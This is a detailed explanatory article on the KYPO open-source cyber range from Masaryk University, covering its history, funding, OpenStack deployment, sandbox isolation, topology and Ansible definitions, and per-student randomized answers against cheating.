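# KYPO, the open-source cyber range from Masaryk University

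## What KYPO is and why a university built it

The KYPO Cyber Range Platform (KYPO) is open-source software for building isolated computer networks in which people practise attack and defence. Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic, began developing it in 2013 and released it publicly in 2020. Active development has since ended, according to the university's undated project page, *KYPO Cyber Range Platform*, and the work continues in a compatible successor, the CyberRangeCZ Platform.

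KYPO is short for the Czech *kybernetický polygon*. Masaryk University explained in *10th anniversary of the KYPO Cyber Range Platform* (2023) that *polygon* here means a training ground, usually an army's. In *Cloud-based Testbed for Simulation of Cyber Attacks*, Kouřil, Rebok and colleagues (2014) gave their prototype its first English name, the Cybernetic Proving Ground, because it resembled environments used in warfare.

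### Some terms

A cyber range is an isolated computing environment in which people practise or test attacks and defences on realistic systems. For example, students might try to remove an intruder from a copy of a small firm's network, with a mail server, a few desktops and a router, without putting any customer's mail at risk.

The desktops in that copy are virtual machines, which are computers that exist as software on a physical computer, each with its own operating system. Linux running in a window on a Windows laptop is a common example. A cloud is a pool of physical servers together with the software that provides virtual machines and networks on request. A researcher can request ten machines for an afternoon and return them in the evening. KYPO runs on top of a cloud and uses it to build sandboxes, which are isolated copies of a virtual network, each usually for one trainee or one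 team.

Infrastructure as code means describing what to build in text files, instead of having an administrator click through menus and remember the settings. If a file specifies a server running Debian 9 at the address 10.10.20.5, everyone who builds from the file gets the same server.

KYPO emulates networks rather than simulating them, but the two terms are constantly mixed up in the KYPO literature. Emulating a network means running real operating systems and applications on virtual machines. An attacker who scans an emulated web server gets an answer from a working copy of the web server software, including its bugs. Simulating a network means computing the effects of actions in a model. No web server runs, and a program simply looks up that a server has a certain weakness and marks it as captured. Simulation takes much less computing power, but the modeller has to think of everything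 in advance. Tovarňák (2017), in the conference slides *KYPO Cyber Range*, listed full emulation of operating systems and applications among the platform's features and added "(not simulation)", one slide after defining a cyber range as a "simulated representation" of an organisation's network. In the Brno papers, "simulate" nearly always means "emulate".

An AI intrusion agent is a system that chooses and carries out the steps of a network attack with little or no human direction. Given a command line and told to read a file on a company's database server, it might scan the network, break into a weak service and look there for passwords that give it further access, deciding after each result what to try next. KYPO's designers had human trainees and scripted attack tools in mind.

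### A campus network makes a poor laboratory

CSIRT-MU, Masaryk University's computer security incident response team, formed in 2009. The university's computing institute had begun researching network security in 2007, according to the university's magazine. The team worked on detecting intrusions in network traffic and could test its detectors on the large campus network.

Tovarňák listed the problems with experimenting on a live network. Malicious traffic can harm the network's users and servers, so the team couldn't let an attack run its full course and could mostly test only detection methods. They also couldn't repeat an experiment under the same conditions.

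Experiments on a live network also cannot be repeated exactly, a problem that is less obvious than the danger but just as damaging to research. Suppose a detector catches an attack on Monday, a programmer changes its code, and on Tuesday it misses the same attack. She cannot tell whether her change or the day's traffic caused the miss, because Tuesday's traffic is new and will not recur. Kouřil and colleagues required their testbed to allow many repetitions of the same experiment, citing the need to tune and evaluate detectors.

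Some existing cyber ranges were closed to a civilian university like Masaryk. Čeleda, Čegan and colleagues, in *KYPO* (2015), cited an Australian defence survey that had found more than 30 ranges and testbeds worldwide, and supposed that there were also classified ones. The fullest comparison is in *KYPO Cyber Range* (2017), by Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues, the paper that Tovarňák's slides accompanied. The US National Cyber Range could grow to 40,000 nodes and return to a saved starting point, so that testers could rerun a test with one variable changed. This was very close to what the Brno team wanted, but the range was for American government bodies. In his slides, Tovarňák likewise complained of ranges that admitted only military users.

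That complaint does not apply to DeterLab, an open facility hosted by two Californian universities, which researchers could reach with a web browser and an SSH client (SSH is the standard protocol for logging in to a remote machine). Kouřil and colleagues in Brno objected to it on technical grounds, because DETER, the project behind DeterLab, relied on Emulab, an older testbed system that restricted the networks users could build, for example to version 4 of the internet protocol. Several other testbeds needed their own dedicated servers, with high initial costs and little room to grow. The case for a new platform therefore depended on a different failing in each existing one. The objection to DeterLab looks like the weakest, since its maintainers could in principle have lifted such limits.

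The prototype's first published test shows what the team wanted to do with it. Kouřil and colleagues built two small networks, one standing in for the internet and one for a company. On the internet side, a master machine sent commands through a chat server to a set of bots. The bots then opened many connections to the company's web server and sent it incomplete requests, which tie up the server's resources until it can no longer answer anyone else. The team ran the attack against a server with a protective module and one without it. They could keep everything else the same, which had never been possible on the campus network.

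This kind of comparison needs few runs with a scripted attack tool, which does much the same thing every time. But an AI intrusion agent may take a different route at each attempt, so an evaluator would learn very little from one run per setting.

### The requirements

The developers and the project's stakeholders collected many requirements at the start and ranked them from "must have" down to "would like, but will not have". Vykopal and colleagues published in 2017 the eight must-haves that had shaped the architecture most, and Čeleda and colleagues had given the same eight two years earlier:

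- flexible topologies, from a single machine to several connected networks, with a wide range of operating systems and any software on the machines;
- scale, in the number and power of machines, the size and bandwidth of networks, and the number of sandboxes and users;
- isolation of users and networks from one another and from the outside world, together with the ability to connect external systems at reasonable effort;
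- low cost, which meant ordinary commercial hardware, no dedicated data centre and cheap upkeep;
- built-in monitoring, both live and after the event, with network flows, captured packets and the machines' own logs;
- easy access, through a web browser for beginners and through SSH for experts;
- access as a service, since a typical security team could not easily afford to develop and maintain such a platform;
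- open source, in the components the platform reuses and in what the university releases.

The list omits repeatability, although it was an explicit requirement in the 2014 paper. Čeleda and colleagues still treated it as a property of the sandbox, a single unit of machines, networks and monitoring settings that the platform can create and destroy. In *KYPO*, the slides for the same work, Čeleda, Čegan and colleagues (2015) told a NATO symposium that the sandbox design made experiments "easily repeatable". The developers went further on an early project page, Masaryk University's *KYPO Cyber Range*, where they promised repetition "with precision at any time", thanks to the cloud and scenario templates. These are claims about the design, and testing them would require building the same sandbox many times and comparing the copies.

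Isolation took the most ingenuity. A cyber range is full of deliberately vulnerable machines, and Tovarňák warned that they could become a threat if outsiders could reach them. In the 2014 prototype, each virtual network ran through a special machine that acted as its switch and was invisible to users, and a separate tag on each virtual cable kept the traffic of different links apart. A second network carried commands and measurements. Kouřil and colleagues did not connect users' machines to it, so that an attack that spreads through every interface it finds could not get out of control. The same precaution suits an AI intrusion agent equally well.

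The same requirement covered connections to outside equipment, because some devices cannot run as virtual machines. To connect them, the team built a small box from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The box opens an encrypted tunnel to a sandbox as soon as it starts.

In 2017, Vykopal and colleagues described a problem with monitoring. Whoever controls a machine can tamper with the software that records what happens on it. If the organisers need the record for scoring, they must forbid participants to touch that software, which reminds everyone that the network is staged. If the software is part of the scenario and participants may switch it off, the organisers can lose their data. Recording at the network switch avoids this problem for traffic, but it misses commands that are typed on a machine and never cross the network.

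### Funding and generations

Accounts differ on why the university built KYPO. Masaryk University's *Story*, a year-by-year history on the project website, traces the range to a national shortage of cybersecurity experts. Organisations kept calling CSIRT-MU for help, and in 2011 and 2012 the team talked to the national security authority about a place where experts could learn by practice. Tovarňák, writing much nearer the time, said that research, development and testing had originally motivated KYPO. The state's record of the first grant, *Cybernetic Proving Ground* from the Czech technology agency (TA ČR), mostly supports him, as it puts research into new ways of protecting critical infrastructure first and the education of security teams last. Both motives were probably present from the start, but the order is of some interest because repeated experiments belong to the research purpose,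 while the platform later grew mostly around teaching.

The Interior Ministry funded the first project, which ran from April 2013 to September 2015 and cost 10.5 million Czech crowns, nearly all of it public money. The ministry rated the result excellent. Masaryk University's magazine repeated a press figure of 22 million crowns for the new training ground, which presumably covers more than the research grant. KYPO also had to equip its room, a large space in the faculty's new building that had been set aside for a helicopter simulator until the faculty dropped that plan.

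A second project ran from 2016 to 2019. Its public record, TA ČR's *Simulation, detection, and mitigation of cyber threats endangering critical infrastructure*, lists a cost of 33.6 million crowns and a more practical aim of building realistic copies of critical infrastructure at an affordable cost and in a reasonable time, and automating the preparation of exercises. The same ministry then funded a third project from 2020 to 2022, recorded in Masaryk University's *Research of New Technologies to Increase the Capabilities of Cybersecurity Experts*. Judging only by its title, that project had moved on to training people.

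KYPO now runs on OpenStack, open-source software that creates virtual machines and networks on an organisation's own servers. Its first generation used OpenNebula, a different open-source cloud manager. Kouřil and colleagues wrote the prototype around OpenNebula's command-line tools, and Čeleda and colleagues were still using OpenNebula in 2015. In 2017, Vykopal and colleagues reported that KYPO was running on OpenNebula while being adapted to OpenStack. Recent descriptions can leave the impression that KYPO always ran on OpenStack. For example, *CTF as a Service* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for hacking competitions, gives KYPO's 2013 start and its OpenStack foundation in one sentence.

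*Scalable Learning Environments for Teaching Cybersecurity Hands-on* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2021) describes the OpenStack version as the third generation, in development since 2018, but does not date the second. KYPO probably changed clouds for local reasons. In e-INFRA CZ's *Migration to the new generation of OpenStack cloud services*, the operators of the Czech research cloud date the cloud service on the university's network to 2017 and say it has more than 300 physical machines. In e-INFRA CZ's *Cybersecurity platform*, they also praise OpenStack for offering several ways to automate the creation of machines, networks and firewall rules.

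The early designers tried not to depend on any one cloud. In the 2017 architecture, only one component connected to the cloud, so switching to another would mean rewriting little beyond that component. The third generation was less portable. By 2023, Masaryk University acknowledged that requiring OpenStack might be a limitation for some companies, and hoped to add support for Amazon's cloud.

### What repeated trials would ask of it

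Here, a trial means one attempt by one agent, in one freshly built sandbox under fixed conditions. An evaluator who wants to know how often an AI intrusion agent succeeds, or whether a new agent is better than an old one, needs many trials that start from the same state. The targets must be real software so that the agent's tools have something to exploit. The sandbox must stay isolated even when the attacker acts without human control, and the record must be complete enough for someone who wasn't there to check the score. If several institutions want to pool their results, the same files must also produce the same network on each one's servers.

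Much of this resembles what the Brno team wrote down between 2014 and 2017 for testing detectors. But in 2021 Vykopal and colleagues warned that other people's computing jobs on a shared cloud could disrupt a KYPO session. If that happened, two sandboxes built from identical files would not give two agents identical conditions. Cost is also a concern. *CTF as a Service* classes KYPO among platforms that are architecturally complex and need considerable hardware and specialised expertise. The requirement of access as a service was meant to spare small teams roughly this burden. It is unclear whether a range developed around students and national exercises can give an AI intrusion agent the same network a hundred times, record what it does there, and do so at a price that more than one evaluator would pay.

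## Deploying KYPO on an OpenStack cloud

An institution that wants to run KYPO first needs an OpenStack cloud and help from someone who administers it. OpenStack is the only cloud service KYPO supports, according to Masaryk University's *Platform Components*.

### The OpenStack services

OpenStack consists of separate services, and operators can install some and leave out others. Masaryk University's *OpenStack Requirements* lists four that KYPO depends on.

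Nova starts and stops virtual machines. Each machine gets its size from a flavor, a named combination of processor cores, memory and disk. It gets its contents from an image, a stored copy of an installed operating system. The developers recommend first creating a flavor with one virtual core, 2 GB of memory and a 20 GB disk. Nova must also provide a console, which shows a machine's screen in a web browser even when the machine's network is broken.

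Neutron provides the virtual networks. KYPO must be allowed to create internal networks, since every sandbox needs its own. It also needs floating IP addresses, which an operator can attach to machines on an internal network to make them reachable from outside the cloud. No firewall may restrict these addresses. KYPO does not support provider networks, which an administrator ties to the data centre's physical network, so it cannot run on a cloud that offers only those.

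Keystone checks who is making a request. KYPO logs in with an application credential, a key that a user issues to a program so that the program never holds the user's password.

Heat creates groups of resources from a template that lists machines, networks and the connections between them. Without Heat, a program would have to create each network, wait until it was ready, then create each machine and attach it to its network. Masaryk University's *Topology Instance* describes a design in which KYPO converted each topology definition, the file that lists a sandbox's hosts and networks, into a Heat template.

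Later versions of KYPO replaced Heat with Terraform, which does much the same job from outside the cloud. Heat works only with OpenStack, whereas Terraform can also manage other clouds, an advantage that e-INFRA CZ points out to its users. Terraform replaced Heat in two places, one of which was the installation of KYPO itself. In *How we migrated from Ansible Docker Compose to Helm Kubernetes*, KYPO developer tom_sapak (2022) wrote that Heat and shell scripts had not been flexible enough. For a time the team used Terraform internally while maintaining the Heat version for everyone else, then moved both to the same Terraform modules. The resulting installer, Masaryk University's *kypo-crp-tf-deployment*, lists Nova, Neutron and Keystone as requirements, but not Heat.

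KYPO also used Heat to build sandboxes. According to Masaryk University's *Version 24.06* (2024), the component that builds them switched in June 2024 from Terraform to OpenTofu, an open-source fork, because of Terraform's licence. It must therefore have stopped using Heat by then, although the example configuration in Masaryk University's *Sandbox Provisioning* still includes the identifier of a Heat stack. Someone installing a late version can probably leave Heat out.

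### Installing the cloud and the platform

The developers recommend Kolla-Ansible for institutions without a cloud. It installs each OpenStack component in a container using Ansible, a tool that logs in to machines and configures them according to text files. A container packages a program with everything it needs but shares the host machine's operating system kernel, so it uses far fewer resources than a virtual machine.

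*A Practical Evaluation of KYPO Cyber Range Capacity and Resource Constraints* (Bokri, 2025) describes the whole process on a single server at Cylab, the cybersecurity laboratory of Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Bokri first edited a configuration file to set OpenStack's addresses and choose its services. He then ran three commands to prepare the server, check it and deploy OpenStack, and a fourth to produce the administrator's credentials. After that, he uploaded operating-system images and created flavors.

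The operator then installs KYPO in two Terraform steps. The first creates what Masaryk University's *Overview* calls the base resources: a network, firewall rules, images and two servers. The head server runs KYPO's own services, and the proxy server only forwards SSH connections to sandboxes. Both servers and every sandbox connect to the KYPO base network. The installer can also create the flavors if the operator has administrator rights.

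In the second step, Terraform installs KYPO's services on the head. The head runs Kubernetes, which runs containers and restarts any that fail, and Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes, deploys the containers. By tom_sapak's count, KYPO has 10 microservices (small programs that each do one job and communicate over a network) and up to eight supporting services. The older installer set them up with Ansible and Docker Compose, a simpler way of running several containers together. In tom_sapak's judgement, the change made operations more reliable and deterministic.

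The main components divide the work as follows:

| Component | Job |
|---|---|
| Web portal | Gives users access to the other services through a browser |
| OIDC provider | Checks users' identity when they log in |
| User and Group | Manages accounts, groups and roles, and registers other services |
| Sandbox | Manages sandbox definitions; builds, configures and removes sandboxes |
| Training | Runs sessions in which trainees work through a fixed series of levels |
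| Adaptive Training | Runs sessions whose tasks depend on the trainee's skills |
| Smart Assistant | Works out the most suitable task for a trainee from earlier results |
| Answers Storage | Keeps the correct answers that are unique to each sandbox |
| Elasticsearch Service | Retrieves recorded events and typed commands from a database |
| MITRE Technique | Shows which sessions cover which tactics in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods |
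| Training Feedback | Supplied data for graphs of results; now obsolete |

Most of these components exist for teaching. An evaluator who only wanted many copies of a network would mainly need the Sandbox service, the accounts and the login. The Elasticsearch service would also be useful for its record of what happened.

### From the portal to a running machine

Suppose an instructor wants a sandbox with one vulnerable server. She logs in to the portal, and the OIDC provider confirms her identity. She enters the address of the Git repository that holds the sandbox definition. Git keeps every earlier version of the files, so she also picks the version she wants. She then creates a pool, which is a set of sandboxes built from one definition, and requests one sandbox in it.

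The portal passes her request to the Sandbox service, which reads the files from the repository and works out which machines and networks OpenStack must create. It sends the request for them to OpenStack with KYPO's application credential. Keystone accepts the credential, Neutron creates the networks and Nova starts the machines. The server is now running, but with only a bare operating system. Ansible then sets up the networking inside the sandbox and, in a last stage, installs the software the scenario needs. In Bokri's installation, the portal displayed these steps as a Terraform stage and two Ansible stages.

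A trainee enters an access token, and KYPO assigns her a sandbox from the pool. The portal shows her a map of the network. When she right-clicks the server and opens a console, a gateway program called Apache Guacamole connects to the server by SSH and displays the command line in her browser. She still needs a username and password for the server. Guacamole can also show a graphical desktop if the scenario's author has prepared the server for it. The older console, which goes through OpenStack, still works, but Masaryk University's *Sandbox Access* advises against it because it is slow and has no copy and paste.

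Experienced users can skip the browser and connect from their own terminal, using a downloaded file with a key and SSH settings. The connection goes through the proxy, then through a management machine at the edge of the sandbox, to the target. An automated tool could connect the same way instead of clicking through the portal.

### What keeps sandboxes apart

Every sandbox has its own virtual networks, and different sandboxes can reuse the same addresses. In the master's thesis *Automation of Cyber Range Federation Using KYPO CRP*, Snellings (2023) examined two sandboxes that each contained a network 192.168.20.0/24. A machine at 192.168.20.5 in one has no direct connection to the machine with that address in the other.

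Each sandbox connects to the base network only through a management machine at its edge, which the developers call the Management Access Node (MAN). The original design had two more special machines, one for users' connections and one to link the routers, but of the three, Bokri's 2025 inventory of a sandbox includes only the MAN.

In a normal installation, each sandbox probably has its own MAN. Masaryk University describes a set of management machines for each sandbox, and Bokri counted a MAN's memory and disk in each of his 30 sandboxes. Snellings, however, reported that all the sandboxes in a pool share a MAN, which would weaken the separation considerably because one machine would connect to every sandbox. Even with separate MANs, all of them connect to the same base network as the head and the proxy, so only firewall rules and logins would protect the rest of the range from an attacker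 who took over a MAN.

The management network is a weaker point. Ansible has to reach every machine to configure it, so every machine in a sandbox connects to this network as well as to the scenario's networks. Kouřil and colleagues had deliberately kept users' machines off the equivalent network in the 2014 prototype. In the OpenStack version, a trainee who takes control of a desktop finds a second network interface on it. Unless something blocks her, she could use it to reach a server while bypassing the router she was supposed to break through. She might then solve the exercise in a way its author never intended, which would change what her score measures.

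Masaryk University's FAQ confirms that organisers can close this route by blocking the management network completely once the machines are ready. They then lose their own access and can no longer help a trainee who gets stuck. This would matter less in an unattended test, although anyone collecting files from the machines afterwards would need another way in.

Sandboxes can also reach the internet by default. Masaryk University's *Topology Definition* explains that ordinary hosts can do so only through the sandbox's routers. In his installation, Snellings found that traffic went from the router to the MAN, then to an OpenStack router that replaced the sender's address with its own, and on to the internet through the building's gateway. Replacing the address stops outsiders from opening connections to sandbox machines, but it doesn't stop sandbox machines from opening connections to the outside.

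Snellings used this path to install software from Debian's public servers on a sandbox router. Scenario authors also depend on it when a machine has to fetch a package during setup. But it is open in a new sandbox, so malware in an exercise or an AI intrusion agent could contact a real server unless the operator closes the path first.

Masaryk University's *What's done* reported that the developers had completely isolated trainees' SSH connections from one another, but warned that unfinished features ruled out use in "unrestricted and untrusted environments". The only unfinished features it listed were support for complicated network layouts and a single place for debugging records. Neither obviously justifies such a strong warning, so the reason for it is unclear. The 2024 release fixed unspecified security issues with the trainee role.

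### Hardware and KYPO Lite

For testing, Masaryk University asks for a desktop or virtual machine with 2 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 40 GB of disk. For production, it asks for a virtual machine with 2 cores, 16 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, plus a server with 16 cores, 128 GB of memory, 2 TB of disk and at least two network interfaces. These figures apply to institutions that have to set up OpenStack themselves.

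The testing figure looks far too low. KYPO Lite, the version the developers made for trying out the platform on one machine, needs three times the memory and about six times the disk. Masaryk University's *kypo-lite* specifies 8 virtual cores, 48 GB of memory and 250 GB of disk, though 4 cores are enough for basic functions. In 2023, Snellings reported that the developers advised at least 32 GB of memory, and preferably 44 GB. The KYPO Lite figures are a better guide for planning a test installation.

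The production figure is more plausible, but it isn't tied to a number of sandboxes. Bokri's server had almost twice the recommended memory and slightly less than the recommended disk space, and it ran out of disk space at 30 small sandboxes.

KYPO Lite uses a single main command to create a virtual machine, install OpenStack inside it and then install KYPO on that OpenStack. A sandbox machine is therefore a virtual machine inside another virtual machine, with a third layer if the user has rented the outer computer from a cloud provider. The developers warn that this nesting makes KYPO Lite slow, and recommend it for evaluating the platform and writing scenarios. Its slowness would make it a poor choice for measuring how long an attack takes.

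Instead of using the cloud, trainees can run a sandbox on their own computers with VirtualBox, a free program for running virtual machines. Masaryk University's *Conceptual Architecture* recommends this for large classes because it saves cloud resources, but each trainee then needs a powerful enough computer and has to build the sandbox herself.

### Choosing a cloud

An institution with its own cloud can create the flavors and upload the images that KYPO needs, change the firewall, and decide what else runs on the servers. Vykopal and colleagues warn that other people's jobs on a shared cloud can disturb a session, so control over what else runs matters for repeated tests. The institution also has to buy the hardware and keep someone who understands OpenStack, and finding that person may be harder than getting the hardware.

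An academic cloud removes most of this work. e-INFRA CZ presents KYPO as an example of what researchers can do on its OpenStack cloud and calls the cloud the optimal choice for KYPO. e-INFRA CZ is recommending its own service, but the claim is reasonable for Czech users because KYPO's developers work at a university that uses the same infrastructure, and their cloud projects already contained every flavor that the example scenarios need. A university elsewhere would have to ask its operator about each requirement, because only an administrator can install or configure several of them.

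KYPO became compatible with commercial OpenStack providers in 2021 with release 21.04, which let operators choose between the SPICE and VNC console systems, according to CONCORDIA, a European cybersecurity consortium that included Masaryk University. Customers of these providers usually cannot create flavors, so they have to replace the flavors in each topology definition with ones the provider sells. Two institutions that start from the same files could therefore end up with machines of different sizes, which would make a comparison of their results unreliable.

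Amazon, Google and Microsoft run their own cloud software instead of OpenStack, so KYPO cannot be deployed on them in the normal way, although its successor supports more clouds. KYPO Lite, however, includes its own OpenStack, and the developers report that it works well on two types of Google machine. This is the cheapest way to try KYPO without buying anything, if a slow range is acceptable.

For teaching, an academic cloud seems the best choice where one is available. For repeated measurements, an institution's own servers are better.

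### What outside installers found

Snellings chose KYPO partly because its installation guide was "very easy to follow", but he ran into several faults in KYPO Lite. The installation could stop near the end with a timeout error. To get around this, he removed the last few commands from the installation script, ran the rest, then logged in to the new virtual machine and typed the removed commands himself. After he restarted the virtual machine, everything OpenStack had been running stayed off until he started it again.

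The third fault came from the age of the software. The sandbox routers ran Debian 9, which the developers had strongly recommended for routers in 2021. By 2023, Debian had moved that version's packages to an archive, so installing anything on the routers failed. Snellings had to add a step to his sandbox definition to point the routers to the archive. A sandbox definition that relies on public package servers can stop working even if it hasn't been changed.

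Bokri had fewer complaints. His outside partners could not reach the portal because it was on the cloud's internal network. He added a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that lets remote computers join a private one, and wrote a small script to create the users' credentials. After that, every participant reached a sandbox and the platform remained stable. His installation shows that a single laboratory could still get KYPO running in November 2025.

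Deploying KYPO on OpenStack may become harder. The Terraform installer supports the OpenStack releases from Train (2019) to Yoga (2022), and the developers said only that it might work on newer ones. Upgrading KYPO itself could also be disruptive. Masaryk University's *Version 22.12* (2022) advised operators to remove all their sandboxes because the format of the sandbox identifiers had changed.

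The harshest criticism comes from *CTF as a Service*, a 2026 paper whose review of earlier work calls platforms like KYPO complex and demanding. The paper does not report installing KYPO. Jimeno Miguel and Izal Azcárate, who wrote it, wanted to host competitions made up of separate small puzzles, and built their own system from containers on Proxmox, a different virtualisation platform. They objected mainly to the overhead of starting full virtual machines for each puzzle. This objection is fair for their purpose, but it applies less to an evaluator who wants an attacker to move through a realistic network of several machines, some of them running Windows.

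But they are right about the expertise, since the developers themselves count up to 18 services, and Masaryk University offers professional help to institutions that don't want to set up OpenStack and KYPO themselves.

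## Describing a network in a sandbox definition

Once KYPO is running, someone has to describe the networks it should build. Each description is a sandbox definition, a Git repository of text files that the author writes outside the platform. The simplest one, according to KYPO's *Sandbox Definition*, has this layout:

```
topology.yml
variables.yml          (optional)
provisioning/
    playbook.yml
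```

The topology definition, `topology.yml`, lists the hosts, routers, networks and addresses. The `provisioning` folder holds the provisioning definition, and its main file, `playbook.yml`, contains the Ansible instructions for installing and configuring software on those machines. The playbook is required even if there is nothing to install, in which case a single line is enough. The optional `variables.yml` describes values that should differ between sandboxes.

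These files are largely declarative, which means that the author states the result she wants and the tools work out the steps. For example, she writes that a server has the address 10.10.20.5, but not how to assign it. *How to design your hands-on cybersecurity training in KYPO CRP*, Masaryk University's field manual for exercise designers, describes Ansible in the same way, saying that administrators tell it what should be done but not how.

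Ansible is only partly declarative. A single task is declarative, so if the author asks for a web server and the machine already has one, Ansible leaves it alone. But Ansible runs tasks in the order they are written, so a playbook fails if the task that starts a service comes before the task that installs it. *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) lists this dependence on order among the differences between Ansible and a rival tool.

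### The small-sandbox example

Vykopal and colleagues published a complete topology definition called `small-sandbox` in 2021. It describes a computer called `home` and a computer called `server`, each on its own network behind its own router. This extract, with comments added, covers the server, its network and its address:

```yaml
hosts:
  - name: server
    base_box:
      image: debian-9-x86_64   # operating system
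      man_user: debian         # account for Ansible
    flavor: tiny1x2            # size of the machine

networks:
  - name: server-switch
    cidr: 10.10.20.0/24        # range of addresses

net_mappings:
  - host: server
    network: server-switch
    ip: 10.10.20.5
```

The server starts from a Debian 9 Linux image. Ansible logs in as the user `debian`, and the flavor `tiny1x2` gives the server one processor core and 2 GB of memory. The notation `10.10.20.0/24` covers the 256 addresses from 10.10.20.0 to 10.10.20.255. Each entry under `net_mappings` attaches one host to one network at one address. In the full file, `home` is at 10.10.30.5 on a second network, 10.10.30.0/24.

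A similar list, `router_mappings`, gives `server-router` the address 10.10.20.1 on the server's network and `home-router` the address 10.10.30.1 on the other network. The file ends with a group named `user-accessible`, which contains `home` and `home-router`. The group is only a label that lets the author configure both machines with one instruction, and it does not set permissions despite its name.

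KYPO uses the definition to generate an inventory, a list of machines and the addresses where Ansible can reach them. The inventory that Masaryk University published for its own version of `small-sandbox` shows how traffic crosses the network. When a router has no specific route for an address, it sends the traffic to the MAN, the management machine at the edge of the sandbox, which has a route back to each network. A message from `home` to `server` therefore passes through `home-router`, the MAN and `server-router`. The inventory also lists a second address for the server, 192.168.128.2, on the management network that Ansible uses.

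In a sandbox definition, names must be unique, address ranges must not overlap, and each network should connect to one router. Hosts should also avoid the lowest addresses in a network. Masaryk University warns that OpenStack reserves either the first address or the first one after the router's, and that the choice is not deterministic. If a host has been given the reserved address, the build may fail, so the same file could work one time and fail the next. The example avoids this problem by putting the routers at .1 and the hosts at .5.

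There are at least three published copies of `small-sandbox`, and they differ. `home` runs Debian in the paper and Windows 10 in the documentation. The setting called `man_user` in the paper is `mgmt_user` in the documentation, so a later version of KYPO may well reject the paper's copy. The documentation's copy also misspells the name of the protocol for managing the Windows machine, and its published inventory puts `server-router` in a group where the definition has `home-router`. The developers archived a third copy as Masaryk University's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform Topology Definition* (2020), with a version number and a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. Because the name `small-sandbox` alone doesn't identify a network, experimenters who want others to repeat their work should cite a copy like this one.

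### Base boxes and Packer

When OpenStack starts the machines, each contains only its base box, a minimal installation of an operating system. In April 2021, the available base boxes included several versions of Linux, two of Windows, and Kali, a version of Linux with tools for attacking and testing networks.

The KYPO team makes its base boxes with Packer, an open-source tool. Packer starts from an installation disc or a virtual hard drive and follows a configuration file, which can supply the installer's settings and set up user accounts. It then saves the finished disk as an image. It can produce separate images for OpenStack and VirtualBox from the same configuration file.

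A sandbox definition can also use images from other suppliers. Vykopal and colleagues think custom images are more transparent and perform better, but take a lot of work to make and require skills that instructors may lack. They therefore published their own images.

An author could put everything into the image, including the web server, the website and the deliberate weaknesses, and not use Ansible. Vykopal and colleagues decided against this because a finished image is hard to modify. With a small base box and a readable list of changes, an instructor can reuse most of an old exercise in a new one, but Ansible has to repeat the installation every time KYPO builds a sandbox.

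### Installing a web server

In the slides that accompanied the paper, Vykopal and colleagues gave a short example of a provisioning definition. Its first task installs a web server and a database. This shortened version leaves out the database:

```yaml
- hosts: server
  become: true
  tasks:
    - name: Set up the web server
      apt:
        name: [apache2, php5]
        state: present
```

The first line selects the machine called `server` in the topology definition, and `become: true` gives Ansible administrator rights there. The task uses `apt`, Debian's package manager, to install the Apache web server and PHP, a language for writing websites. The line `state: present` means that each package should be installed when the task finishes. The next task in the slides copies a web application's files into the folder Apache serves pages from.

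This task would probably fail on the server in `small-sandbox`, because Debian 9 replaced PHP 5 with PHP 7 and `apt` would find no `php5` package. The two examples in the slides only illustrate the format and weren't presented as a working sandbox. But this kind of mistake is common in sandbox definitions, because each file is valid by itself and the problem appears only when KYPO builds the sandbox.

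Larger playbooks group tasks into roles. A role might contain everything needed to set up a mail server. An author can write her own roles or download them from Ansible's public collection.

Instead of naming machines one at a time, the author can address a group. KYPO creates seven groups automatically, and she may add others but not redefine these. In the documentation's version of `small-sandbox`, they contain the following machines:

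| Group | What it contains | Machines in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `management` | The management machine | `man` |
| `routers` | All routers | `server-router`, `home-router` |
| `hosts` | All hosts | `server`, `home` |
| `ssh_nodes` | Hosts and routers that Ansible reaches by SSH | `server` and both routers |
| `winrm_nodes` | Hosts and routers that Ansible reaches by WinRM, a Windows protocol | `home` |
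| `user_accessible_nodes` | Machines on networks that users may enter | `home`, `home-router` |
| `hidden_hosts` | Hosts missing from the trainee's map | `server` |

With these groups, an author can, for example, turn on logging on every router without knowing how many there are. Ansible's built-in group `all` needs more care because the published inventory also lists the MAN and the proxy, which serves every sandbox on the range. A task for `all` might therefore change a machine that other people are using.

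### Different answers in each sandbox

Students with identical sandboxes can simply pass the answers around. To prevent this, Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments*, presented a generator that gives each student different values in the same network. KYPO offers the same technique through `variables.yml`. This entry comes from KYPO's *APG Variables*, where APG stands for automatic problem generation:

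```yaml
telnet_port:
  type: port
  min: 1500
  max: 65000
  prohibited: [2323]
```

Telnet is an old, unencrypted protocol for logging in to a remote machine, and a port is a number that identifies one service on a computer. KYPO picks a different port in this range for each sandbox, and a playbook that refers to `telnet_port` makes the Telnet service listen on that port. The author excludes 2323 because it is a well-known alternative Telnet port that a student might guess. In the training definition, the file that sets out the tasks, she enters the variable's name instead of a fixed answer. Other variables can produce usernames, passwords and whole sentences.

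The original generator ran on the students' own computers. It converted an identifier, such as an email address, into a seed, the starting value from which a program computes its "random" choices. The same seed always leads to the same choices, so an instructor could rebuild one student's sandbox with the same answers. *APG Variables* describes the values in KYPO only as random, so anyone who needs to rebuild a particular KYPO sandbox should save its values.

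The network itself doesn't change from student to student. Vykopal and colleagues wanted every student to have the same structure with different content, unlike SecGen, a British system that can put different services and vulnerabilities into each copy. In their generator, every student has to find the Telnet service, get in and look for the same kind of file. They left automatically generating a network whose hosts all have random but valid addresses for future work.

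They tried the generator on a homework assignment in a course with 207 students, of whom 178 solved at least one task. Five of the eight answers were personalized. The team found seven suspicious cases, although some were weak. In the most suggestive one, a student submitted another student's port number 90 seconds before its owner did, and said he had typed a random number.

Personal answers cannot prevent students from sharing the steps of a solution, because the same steps work in every sandbox. In another case, two roommates submitted their answers to one task within 68 seconds of each other. One admitted that they had worked together, but said they had shared only the steps and not the answer. In an interview after the deadline, the team also found that a student who was supposed to obtain a secret by capturing network traffic had read it directly from a file, so his answer was correct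 but he hadn't practised the skill.

Some of the personal answers also had few possible values. The password was a number from 1300 to 2000, excluding 1337, which left 700 possibilities. If the generator chose evenly, about 22 pairs among the 178 students would have had the same password by chance, so matching passwords were poor evidence of copying. The port numbers came from a range about 90 times larger, so matching ports were much better evidence.

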